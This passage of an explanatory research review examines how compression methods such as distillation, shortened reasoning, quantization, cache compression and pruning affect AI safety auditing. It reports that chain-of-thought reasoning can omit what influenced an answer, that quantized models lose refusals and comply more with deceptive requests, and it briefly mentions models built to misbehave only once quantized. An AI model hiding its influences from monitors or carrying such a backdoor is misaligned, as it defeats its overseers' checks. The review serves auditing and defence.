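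Young's twelve models included DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning chains developers have used to train many distilled students, though the study was not designed to compare students with their teachers. An earlier study that Young cites found that R1 acknowledged hints only 39% of the time. A student trained on such chains sees many examples of reasoning that omits an influence on the answer, so it probably would not learn to acknowledge hints more often than R1 does. Running the same hint test on R1 and its students would check this inference.

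There is better evidence on whether distilled models use their written reasoning at all. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compared models' answers before and after reasoning. Distilled reasoning models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for full reasoning models. They were also less certain before reasoning. Distilled models therefore seem to rely on their written reasoning, which helps anyone monitoring them, because a model that needs to write out its reasoning can do less of it unseen. The written reasoning may still omit factors that influenced the answer.

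Students may also learn some of the ways their teachers attend to a chain of reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) measured which sentences in a chain drew the most attention from later ones. A Llama student's pattern matched its teacher's more closely after distillation than before.

Tools built for ordinary models may fail on distilled ones. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tested a tool that flags an answer as more reliable when the model's uncertainty falls at every step. On school maths problems, it flagged 56.3% of an ordinary model's chains but only 17 of 1,319 (1.3%) from a distilled model. Chain length is a likely cause. If uncertainty had an 80% chance of falling at each step, a three-step chain would pass 51% of the time and an eight-step chain 17%. The number of steps at which uncertainty failed to fall still predicted which of the distilled model's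 answers were wrong. The test covered only one distilled model.

### Better answers with worse reasoning

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical reasoning written by a much larger DeepSeek model. Its accuracy on exam questions, based on a majority vote over 64 attempts, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. Another language model judged each reasoning step in isolation for factual errors. The share of steps judged to have errors rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, although the DeepSeek model's rate was only 17.3%.

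The exact figures depend on the judge, but the increase in errors seems solid. Every judge tested found one, and a clinical expert who didn't know which model had written each step found errors in 27.4% of the original model's steps and 40.7% of the student's. Even when both models answered correctly, the student's reasoning had more errors (37.5% against 22.1%). The increase was smaller in larger students, and training on the teacher's reasoning reduced errors in Mistral-7B, which was much weaker at the start.

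This study measured whether the reasoning steps were true, not whether they were faithful. A model can reach its answer through a false step, or write a true step that it didn't use. False steps are a problem for a doctor who reads the reasoning, whether or not they are faithful. The main lesson for auditors is that they can't infer much about the quality of the student's reasoning from the teacher's clean reasoning or the student's better score.

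Checking that the teacher's chains of thought end in the right answer doesn't solve this. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared teachers that were given the answer with teachers that were not. Students trained on chains from the teachers given the answer scored 16.2 points lower on a maths test. Most of the drop came from chains that stated the answer early instead of working it out.

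### Shortening the reasoning

Long chains of reasoning take a lot of computation, so developers also train or prompt models to write shorter ones. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, compared 21 versions that reason briefly with the original models. They measured how often the models responded safely to harmful requests, how often they recognised that the text provided didn't answer a question, and how accurate they were across 29 languages. They also tested one model family on harmful tasks that involve using tools.

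Nineteen of the 21 did worse than the original on at least one measure, which is about what chance would produce. If three measures each have an even chance of rising or falling, at least one falls 7 times out of 8. The large drops are more convincing evidence of a real decline. L1, a method that trains a model to keep to a length limit, cut safe responses by 10 points in Qwen3-8B and recognition of unanswerable questions by 16 points in a model with 1.5 billion weights.

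These losses can be avoided. Zeng and colleagues trained three models on pairs of answers in which the shorter answer was also better. Two of the three improved on every measure. The third, Qwen3-8B, lost 3.8 points on safety, but its chains of thought on two maths tests became 19.3% shorter with no loss of accuracy.

Length itself doesn't seem to be what does the damage:

| Model and method | Average tokens on harmful requests | Safe responses |
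|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 682 | 68.8% |
| L1 (exact length) | 553 | 58.8% |
| Told to be concise | 880 | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, original | 1,378 | 71.5% |
| Weights averaged with another model's | 224 | 75.2% |
| Trained on shorter, better answers | 376 | 82.2% |

Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise made its reasoning on harmful requests longer and its responses less safe. The two versions of the DeepSeek model that shortened their reasoning most became safer. Refusals may partly explain the link between shorter reasoning and safer responses, since a model that refuses at once has little to write. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that safety depends simply on having enough space to reason.

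### Shorter text and less informative text

Zeng and colleagues did not test whether shortened reasoning still includes what influenced the answer, and the length of a reasoning chain is a poor guide to whether it does. If a user suggests answer B and the model writes "The user thinks it's B, and I have no better idea," an auditor learns more from that sentence than from a page of plausible argument for B that never mentions the user. In the earlier study that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer chains when they left out a hint they had used than when they mentioned it.

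Shortening a model's reasoning can also remove steps that don't affect its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deletes steps one at a time and checks whether the answer changes. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary to the answer, while in OpenAI's o4-mini the figure was 74–88% on five of six tasks. Cutting an unnecessary step may take nothing useful from an auditor, but cutting a step from the reasoning of a model like o4-mini would probably remove part of the working.

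Even this test can classify the sentence an auditor most needs as unnecessary. If a model writes "the user suggested B" and then argues for B, deleting the first sentence may leave the answer unchanged, because the suggestion is still in the prompt. A method that shortened chains by removing steps that fail the test would then delete the only record of what influenced the model.

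## Whether safety test results hold for the version people use

An auditor can repeat a safety test on any compressed version of a model, but testing every version takes time and money. Someone who downloads a 4-bit model therefore often has to guess how it handles dangerous requests, based on tests of the original and evidence that the compressed model still answers ordinary questions well.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that this guess is usually right at 8 bits and unreliable at 4. Some 4-bit models refuse harmful requests as often as their originals, or slightly more often, while others lose most of their refusals. Whether the refusal rate rises or falls, and by how much, depends on the model, the compression method and the kind of request.

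### Flips

A flip is an answer that changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, when someone compresses the model. Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after compression:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 75 | 5 |
| Wrong before | 5 | 15 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, but 10% of the answers have flipped. If b answers go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, out of n questions, then

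$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{c-b}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

Accuracy stays the same whenever gains and losses cancel, however many there are.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) named the measure, although researchers had used a similar one on compressed BERT models in 2021. The paper compared six quantization methods on seven question-answering tasks. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. GPTQ at 8 bits was the exception, with hardly any flips. The count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised it by roughly 20% to 40% on multiple-choice tasks.

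It is surprising that gains and losses balance, because on a question with four options, a random change to a right answer always makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer makes it right only a third of the time. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the model's confidence, which is lower when it is wrong, so its wrong answers change more often. On a broad exam called MMLU, the gap in probability between Llama-2-70B's first and second choices averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantizing the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that got 60% of questions right would lose 3.0 percentage points of accuracy, and its wrong answers to another 5.3% of questions would change. If about half of those became right, accuracy would barely move.

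If a compressed model starts to explain how to make a nerve agent and stops explaining how to pick a lock, its refusal rate is unchanged. This matters in a safety test because the new refusal doesn't make up for the lost one. It may not matter much if a trivia chatbot gets different questions right after compression, as long as it gets the same number right.

### How many decisions lie near a tie

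Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out what determines the number of flips. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 open models. Most of the alterations were ordinary compression methods, and one was random noise. Felicio counted a flip whenever the original and the copy, given the same text, had different most likely next tokens, whether or not the copy's token was better.

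As with a probe's verdict, a token flips only if the disturbance is larger than the margin, here the gap between the two leading candidates. The flip rate then depends on how many decisions are close:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \frac{\rho \cdot \text{average shift in the margin}}{2}$$

Here ρ is the density of decisions near a tie. If 4% of decisions have a margin below 0.2, ρ is 0.04/0.2, or 0.2. A compression method that typically shifts margins by 0.1 would flip about 0.2 × 0.1 / 2, or 1%, of decisions. The formula divides by 2 because about half the shifts widen the margin instead of narrowing it. On each of the five collections of text, the typical measured flip rate was within 9% of the formula's prediction.

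The same compressed model should therefore have many flips on a test of borderline requests and few on a test of blatant ones, which it refuses by a wide margin.

Felicio also looked for a published statistic from which a reader could estimate flips. Makers of compressed models sometimes report the KL divergence from the original, but the conversion varies a great deal. A divergence of 0.01 could mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flipped, depending on the model and the text. Total variation works better:

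$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)|$$

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between each token v's probability in the original (p) and in the copy (q). Averaged over a text, it was close to the flip rate. The median ratio of flips to total variation was 1.05, and the ratio was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of copies. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means that about 3% of tokens flipped.

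A flip rate measures how much a model changed, not whether it got worse, so an auditor also needs to know the direction of the flips. In one comparison, Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B by two methods that caused nearly the same number of flips on school maths problems. Magnitude pruning lowered the model's accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

### Good answers and fewer refusals

A drop in accuracy could still be a useful warning if models that became less safe also became less capable. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this on 45 quantized versions of six models, the largest with about 7 billion weights. The study measured how often each version refused harmful requests and scored the quality of its ordinary answers, using measures such as similarity to reference answers.

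Nine versions scored no more than 2 points below the original on quality, and some scored higher, while their refusal rates fell by at least 10 points. A tenth just missed the quality cut-off. Refusal rates fell by 11 to 68 points across the ten. A developer who ran safety tests only on models that looked damaged in quality tests would have released all of these without testing their safety.

| Format | Versions | Quality kept, refusals down 10 points or more | Largest change in refusals, by AI judge (points) |
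|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 (and the near miss) | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Versions that people would all describe as "4-bit" had very different results. None of the 4-bit versions in GGUF, the file format that Ollama and similar programs use, moved by more than 2.7 points. But seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions lost many refusals without losing quality.

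Rounding may not explain the whole contrast. The GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell by 68 points, but its quality score rose by 8.5, and rounding errors don't normally improve a model that much. The AWQ and GPTQ versions used different software from the GGUF ones, so another difference, such as how the software formatted prompts, may have contributed. People using the compressed model would get fewer refusals either way, but the fix would depend on the cause.

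Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. No 3-bit version changed by more than 8.2 points by the AI judge's labels, but one lost 13.6 points on Kadadekar's main measure. In one extreme case, the judge's count differed by 65 points from a count based on typical refusal phrases for the same model. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. Its labels left all ten dangerous versions in the same category, but no people checked the labels.

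Among the seven AWQ and GPTQ versions, larger models had smaller losses: 62 and 68 points for the model with 1 billion weights, 55 points for Phi-2 with 2.7 billion, 21 to 23 points for the one with 3 billion, and 12 to 16 points for the one with 7 billion. Models a hundred times larger may not have similar losses.

Kadadekar also reports that each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure had a positive correlation in some models and a negative one in others. This is weak evidence against using quality as a guide to safety. If the signs were random, all six models would have the same sign only about 3% of the time, so nearly every pairing would have mixed signs anyway. The study found no consistent relationship, but the ten dangerous versions are better evidence that quality is an unreliable guide in practice.

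### The refusal direction did not give a warning

An auditor examining a model's internals cannot take a nearly unchanged refusal direction as assurance that the model still refuses. Chhabra and Khalili found that quantization leaves this direction almost exactly where it was. Kadadekar found the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every quantized version tested, yet some of those versions had lost more than half of their refusals. This can happen if the model writes along the direction less strongly or later layers respond to it less.

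Three other internal measures were no better for identifying the dangerous versions. One was quantization error in the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. The error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in others, which could help explain why refusals are fragile, but this gap appeared in both safe and dangerous versions.

The wording of refusals was more informative. Dangerous versions tended to drop their stock opening phrases, begin refusals in more varied ways and write longer ones. Kadadekar combined four such signs into a score that flagged all ten dangerous versions for full safety testing and put 23 of the 45 versions in a low-risk group. The score's weights and cut-off came from the same 45 versions, so it may do worse on other versions. It also saves an auditor only the work of labelling the answers, because computing it already requires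 putting harmful requests to both versions.

### Refusals when only the attention cache is compressed

A model's name doesn't show whether the developer has compressed its attention cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test and counted the refusals that turned into compliance when the cache was compressed. The table shows seven of the models.

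| Model | Refused by original | Refusals lost at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 80.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 93.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 98.4% |

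No model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals at 8 bits, but every model lost at least half at 2 bits. Between those levels, the models differ so much that one model's result is little help in predicting another's, even within the same family. At 4 bits, the larger Qwen model kept nearly all its refusals, while the smaller one lost 90%.

Most of the worst results would have been noticed. At 2 bits, perplexity rose about tenfold or more in every model, and the smaller Qwen's perplexity at 4 bits rose from 6.5 to about 45,000. At 2 bits the models also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous. Yi-1.5-9B's false refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. These models had largely lost the ability to tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, along with many other abilities.

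Mistral-7B and Mixtral at 4 bits are more worrying because they still worked well. Mixtral refused 72.7% of the requests both before and after compression, yet about 40 of its 378 refusals turned into compliance, and it began refusing about 40 requests that it used to answer. Mistral-7B lost about 50 refusals and gained about 44, so its refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%. The flip count matters because an auditor who compared only the refusal rates would have seen almost no change in either model. It would also be misleading to say that Mistral-7B became 15% less safe, because that figure ignores the new refusals.

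Both models refused fewer requests than the others before compression, which suggests that more of their decisions were close between refusing and complying. A second test in the same study, HarmBench, also supports this explanation. Its 320 requests were harder for the models to recognise as harmful, so they refused only 36% to 73% of them at full precision. At 8 bits, all eleven models lost a larger share of their refusals on HarmBench (0.5% to 10%) than on AdvBench. The finding that 8 bits is nearly harmless is therefore partly a result of using AdvBench, the easier test.

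### Not every 8-bit format is equally mild

The 8-bit results above come from simulated rounding onto an evenly spaced grid. Servers often instead use FP8, an 8-bit format that stores each number's scale in some of its bits. One variant has two bits left for the digits. Between 4 and 8, it can represent only 4, 5, 6 and 7, so 5.4 rounds to 5.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested FP8 caches in vLLM, a widely used serving program. Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with the FP8 format that has two mantissa bits and 7.1% with the one that has three, compared with 0.2% under simulated 8-bit rounding. This is only one model, and an unusually sensitive one, but the results mean that knowing a cache is 8-bit is not enough to conclude that earlier safety tests still apply.

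The effect on ordinary question-answering also varies widely by model and method. Dutta and colleagues used SmoothQuant to round weights and activations to 8 bits. This changed 3.1% of Llama-2-70B's right answers on MMLU and 36.4% of Yi-34B's. Another 8-bit method changed only 1.6% of Yi-34B's right answers.

The damage is sometimes easy to repair. Keeping the cache of Qwen-2.5-7B's first two layers at 16 bits reduced its lost refusals at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. For Mistral-7B, giving each group of 64 dimensions its own step size worked better, and roughly halved the number of lost refusals. But a developer has to know about the problem to repair it, and measuring perplexity would not have revealed it in Mistral-7B.

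### Deception and refusal at 4 bits

Compression can affect different aspects of safety differently. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) ran Qwen3-4B at four settings on 300 prompts from each of several tests. Another language model judged whether Qwen3-4B had complied with requests to deceive someone and with plainly unsafe requests.

| Qwen3-4B | Complied with deceptive requests | Complied with unsafe requests | Followed harmless instructions |
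|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 14.7% | 83.3% |
| 8-bit | 47.0% | 13.3% | 80.3% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 45.3% | 11.0% | 77.7% |
| Plain 4-bit rounding | 53.7% | 19.0% | 82.3% |

With plain 4-bit rounding, the model went along with deception 11 points more often but followed harmless instructions about as well as before. With AWQ, it refused more unsafe requests than the original but was the worst at following harmless instructions. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that requests to deceive are more sensitive to compression because they are subtler, which would fit the near-tie explanation.

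The increase in deception is probably real, but the changes in refusal may not be. With 300 requests, two independent measurements of a rate near 15% can easily differ by 6 points by chance. The rise to 19.0% represents 13 more harmful answers, and the fall to 11.0% represents 11 fewer. Prosvirnin and colleagues found no change in the same model's harmful answers at 4 bits.

Because both versions answered the same requests, a count of flips could settle the matter. If b refusals turned into compliance and c went the other way, the usual test divides the net change by the spread that chance would produce:

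$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance. A net loss of 13 refusals could come from losing 15 and gaining 2, which gives 3.2, or from losing 45 and gaining 32, which gives 1.5. The published refusal rates would be the same in both cases.

Such scores can be misleading, as with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Plain 4-bit rounding raised its compliance with unsafe requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of its responses to those requests that were repetitive also rose, from 3% to 42%. When asked for the meanest possible insult, for example, it fell into a loop about not "insinuating" anyone. Its score on a coding test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. The judge apparently counted some broken text as compliance, so the model may have become less useful to a criminal rather than more dangerous.

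### Medical requests

Privacy rules often require hospitals to run models on their own machines, which gives them a particular reason to use compressed ones. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models with 7 to 8 billion weights, three of them adapted to medicine, after GPTQ quantization to 8 and 4 bits. One test was a set of 450 requests that would breach medical ethics.

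One study concludes that compression to 8 bits is safe for all five models it tested. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose slightly. The rate for Meditron-7B, a medical model that had little safety training, fell from 10.2% to 7.3%. At full precision, refusal rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9% across models. These differences were much larger than any effect of compression, so a hospital's choice of model matters more than its choice of precision.

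Qwen2.5-7B was also among the models that lost the least medical knowledge at 4 bits. Its accuracy on one set of exam questions fell only from 29.7% to 29.2%. A hospital that picked a 4-bit model by its exam scores could have picked the one whose refusals fell the most.

Twagirayezu and Mitra describe that fall as about one in six refused requests turning into compliance, but the refusal rates give only a minimum. Qwen2.5-7B refused 30 fewer requests than before, so it complied with at least 30 that it had previously refused. The number was higher if it also began to refuse some requests that it used to answer, as Mixtral did. The study counted refusals by keywords, which could miss refusals phrased in unfamiliar words, and Twagirayezu and Mitra suspect that this caused Llama's apparent improvement.

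The claim that 8 bits is safe may also have an exception. On open-ended questions about emergencies, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 9.4% at 8 bits and 26.8% at 4 bits. There were only 19 such questions, and the model graded its own answers, so this result is too weak to establish an effect but justifies a larger test.

### Which version did the auditor test?

Three of these studies tested Qwen2.5-7B with some form of 4-bit quantization, and their results differ widely. When Twagirayezu and Mitra quantized its weights with GPTQ, its refusal rate on medical requests fell by 6.6 points. In Kadadekar's tests, the AI judge's results changed by no more than 2.7 points for any 4-bit GGUF model, including this one. In the third study, which kept the weights at full precision and quantized the cache to 4 bits, the model's refusal rate on AdvBench requests fell from 99% to 10%. The studies also used different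 requests, which explains some of the variation.

A safety report therefore needs to give more than a model's name, because its results apply to a particular set of weights, a compression method and precision for each part of the network, a cache format and the software that ran them. If a developer tests the 16-bit weights but serves customers with 4-bit weights and an FP8 cache, the report describes a version that customers never use. NVIDIA's model card for its compressed DeepSeek-V4-Flash identifies the version well but gives no refusal rate.

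The same ambiguity affects any law or company policy that requires safety tests of "the model". A narrow reading would let a developer test only the original, while a broad one could require new tests for each of the hundreds of quantized files that other people make from an open model. A workable rule could require developers to test each version they serve or release themselves, and make others responsible for the versions they create. The evidence above would justify a short refusal test for most 8-bit versions and a fuller one at 4 bits and below.

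Testing only the original model can also miss deliberate harm, because researchers have built models that look benign at full precision and misbehave once someone quantizes them.

### How an outsider can test what a provider serves

Even a careful safety report is of limited use if customers can't tell which version of the model they are using. Many companies sell access to the same open models, and a customer who pays for the full-precision version usually sees only the text the service returns. An auditor who can run a trusted copy of the original model can statistically compare its outputs with the service's.

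Different answers don't prove that a provider has swapped in a compressed model, even with random sampling switched off so that each model always picks its most likely token. Servers running the same model can also produce different answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to several providers and to their own copies of two models. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software. Asking the model doesn't help either, because models can often name their family and developer but can seldom identify their own precision.

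Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a method that needs only one reply from the provider for each prompt. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends a prompt to the provider and gets one reply.
2. The auditor runs the same prompt many times on the trusted copy, with the same sampling settings.
3. The trusted copy scores every reply by how unexpected its words are.
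4. The auditor records where the provider's reply ranks among the others, from 0 to 1.
5. The auditor repeats this for many prompts and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread.

To score a reply, the trusted copy ranks all possible tokens at each position from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens the reply used. A reply whose tokens ranked first, first and third scores (0 + 0 + 1.10)/3, or about 0.37. Zhu and colleagues chose this score because it separated models better than four alternatives.

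If the provider runs the same model, its reply is just one more draw from the same source, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere. If it scores higher than 40 of 100 local replies, with no ties, its rank is 0.40. Over many prompts, a tenth of the ranks should fall below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. The auditor sorts the n ranks and measures how far they depart from an even spread:

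$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad e_i = \frac{i - 0.5}{n}$$

Here r_i is the i-th smallest rank, and e_i is the value it would have if the ranks were evenly spaced. For four prompts, the e_i are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a total of 0.02, while ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61. A real test would use many more prompts. The auditor would reject the provider's claim if a total that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

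Zhu and colleagues report that this test detected substituted models, including 4-bit versions, more often than two earlier methods did with the same number of queries. The test requires a trusted copy of the model, which only the developer has if the model is closed. Customers of a closed model can therefore check whether the service has changed since last month, but not whether it matches the version in the safety report.

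### Why 8-bit versions often go undetected

An 8-bit version's replies are usually so similar to the original's that ordinary text contains little evidence of the change. Total variation makes this precise. Someone who sees one draw and must guess which of two equally likely models produced it can be right at most this often:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{TV}}{2}$$

If the two models' probabilities for a token differ by a total variation distance of 0.02, the best possible guess about which model produced the token is right 51% of the time. An auditor can combine evidence from many tokens and replies, but may need thousands of samples to be confident of such a small difference.

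Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's full-precision output from its 8-bit output, using 10,000 texts from each version of four models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, which is no better than guessing. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger and smaller models of one family with 80%.

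Another test counts how often two replies have the same token in the same position. If replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source, the models probably differ. On smaller models, the test usually detected 8-bit quantization little more than 5% of the time, and always less than 20%. An honest provider would also fail it 5% of the time, so passing was almost no evidence that a provider was serving the unquantized model.

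Benchmark scores don't show whether a model has been compressed. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% when compressed to FP8, and Gemma-2-9B scored 71.9% in both versions. A customer who saw a gap of less than half a point could not rule out a different sampling setting as the cause.

Such similarity is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't establish safety. The tests used everyday conversation, exam questions and encyclopedia text, with almost no borderline requests. A version could be indistinguishable from the original on all of them and still answer some borderline requests that the original refuses. An auditor who cares about refusals would do better to send the service harmful requests directly than to infer its safety from a test of whether it runs the same model.

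### More sensitive tests and their false alarms

Some prompts are much better than others at revealing small differences between models. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, repeatedly ask a service for random digits or short random strings. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each has its own biases. One might return 7 in 40% of its replies and another in 30%. A classifier learns these biases from trusted copies of the models and compares them with the service's replies.

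In a live check, the method flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. It probably succeeded where Cai and colleagues' classifiers almost entirely failed because of its prompt. When a model is asked for a random digit, the ten options are almost equally likely, so even a small disturbance changes the choice. In an ordinary conversation, the model usually favors one word clearly over the others.

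The high rate of flags is also a problem for the auditor. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to both quantization and kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic. Two providers can run the same weights at the same precision with different kernels and get slightly different probabilities, so a test sensitive enough to detect 8-bit rounding may also flag honest providers. Before accusing a provider of using a cheaper version, an auditor would have to measure how much honest providers' results differ from one another.

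Token probabilities contain more information than the text alone. Some services return the log-probability of each token they generate, which an auditor can compare with the values from a trusted copy of the model. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method and say it can detect even quantization. But the values also shifted between software versions and types of processor, and many services don't provide them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic didn't return any.

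Hardware can provide firmer evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can produce a signed record of the code and weights it has loaded. An auditor could publish safety results for one exact set of weights, and a customer could use the record to check that the same weights are producing the answers. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight model this way with 64 requests at once, it generated 943 tokens a second, under 3% fewer than the 971 it generated without the trusted environment. The wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. The provider has to agree to set this up, and the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

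## How compression can make auditing easier

Compression could also help auditors. A network with fewer connections might be simpler to understand, and some memory-saving designs might confine a task to a few components. Auditors can also do more tests on a model that takes less computation to run. This last benefit has the best support, but the extra tests help little if auditors do them on a different version from the one people use.

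### Models trained with mostly zero weights

A single neuron in an ordinary language model can have thousands of inputs, so tracing a behaviour means sorting through a huge number of connections. To avoid this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

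They then compared sparse models with ordinary (dense) ones on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. They measured its size in edges, where an edge is one nonzero weight joining two small parts, such as a neuron and a channel it reads. They then took the geometric mean of the sizes over the 20 tasks.

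The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing strings has nine edges. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

An explanation this detailed can predict failures. One sparse model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, so studying the sparse model also revealed a weakness in ordinary ones.

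Individual weights are easier to explain in sparse models too. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one nonzero weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule describing where the predictions changed. They accepted the rule only if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text. Rules held up reliably for 15% of the weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models. They did so for 9.6% of the weights in a sparse model trained on children's stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no simple explanation.

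### When a small circuit is the wrong one

A small circuit can look convincing without being the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the OpenAI experiment on three language tasks and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the same search on a nonsense task: continuing prompts like "when rita went to the woods," with "when" if the name was a woman's and "is" if it was a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this correctly more than 95% of the time. A sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

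Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people had opposite genders in every example used for the search, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. The full model didn't work that way, since it was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender. But the search often returned a circuit that got nearly all of those cases wrong. An auditor who trusted that circuit would have predicted failures that the model doesn't have.

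Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Drori's version also set deleted parts to zero instead of their averages, which made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful.

### Why pruning for speed is different

OpenAI's sparse models are not compressed models in the usual sense, because they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors handle scattered zeros inefficiently, and on Nvidia's H100 dense matrix multiplication is about 16 times as fast as other arithmetic. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse, although making the model wider could improve both.

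Pruning a finished model is a much milder change than training one to work with very few connections. If a neuron has 4,096 inputs, removing half leaves 2,048, while keeping one in 1,000 leaves about four. A model trained under the stricter limit has to arrange its computations so that each needs few connections, whereas a model pruned after training keeps its old arrangement and loses only the weights that mattered least to its outputs.

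Experiments on pruned models show little sign that pruning makes them easier to interpret. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained before pruning often still reconstruct the pruned models' activations, but lie-detection probes were less accurate after pruning, even when refitted. Distilled models seem to rely on fewer components than their teachers, though some are also worse at the task.

Some weights may connect features that never interact on real text, which makes a circuit look more complicated than it is. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on how language models work inside, raises the hope that removing these "interference weights" would leave a sparse model whose circuits can be read from its weights. Wanda and magnitude pruning don't target such weights, so a pruning method that does might make auditing easier than they do.

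Auditors might get more from a sparse model by using it to examine a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed a sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second example, about colons in code, worked less well. The researchers suggest training such a sparse model on a narrow topic such as deception or refusal, which would need much less computation than explaining a whole frontier model.

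### Models whose attention heads share keys and values

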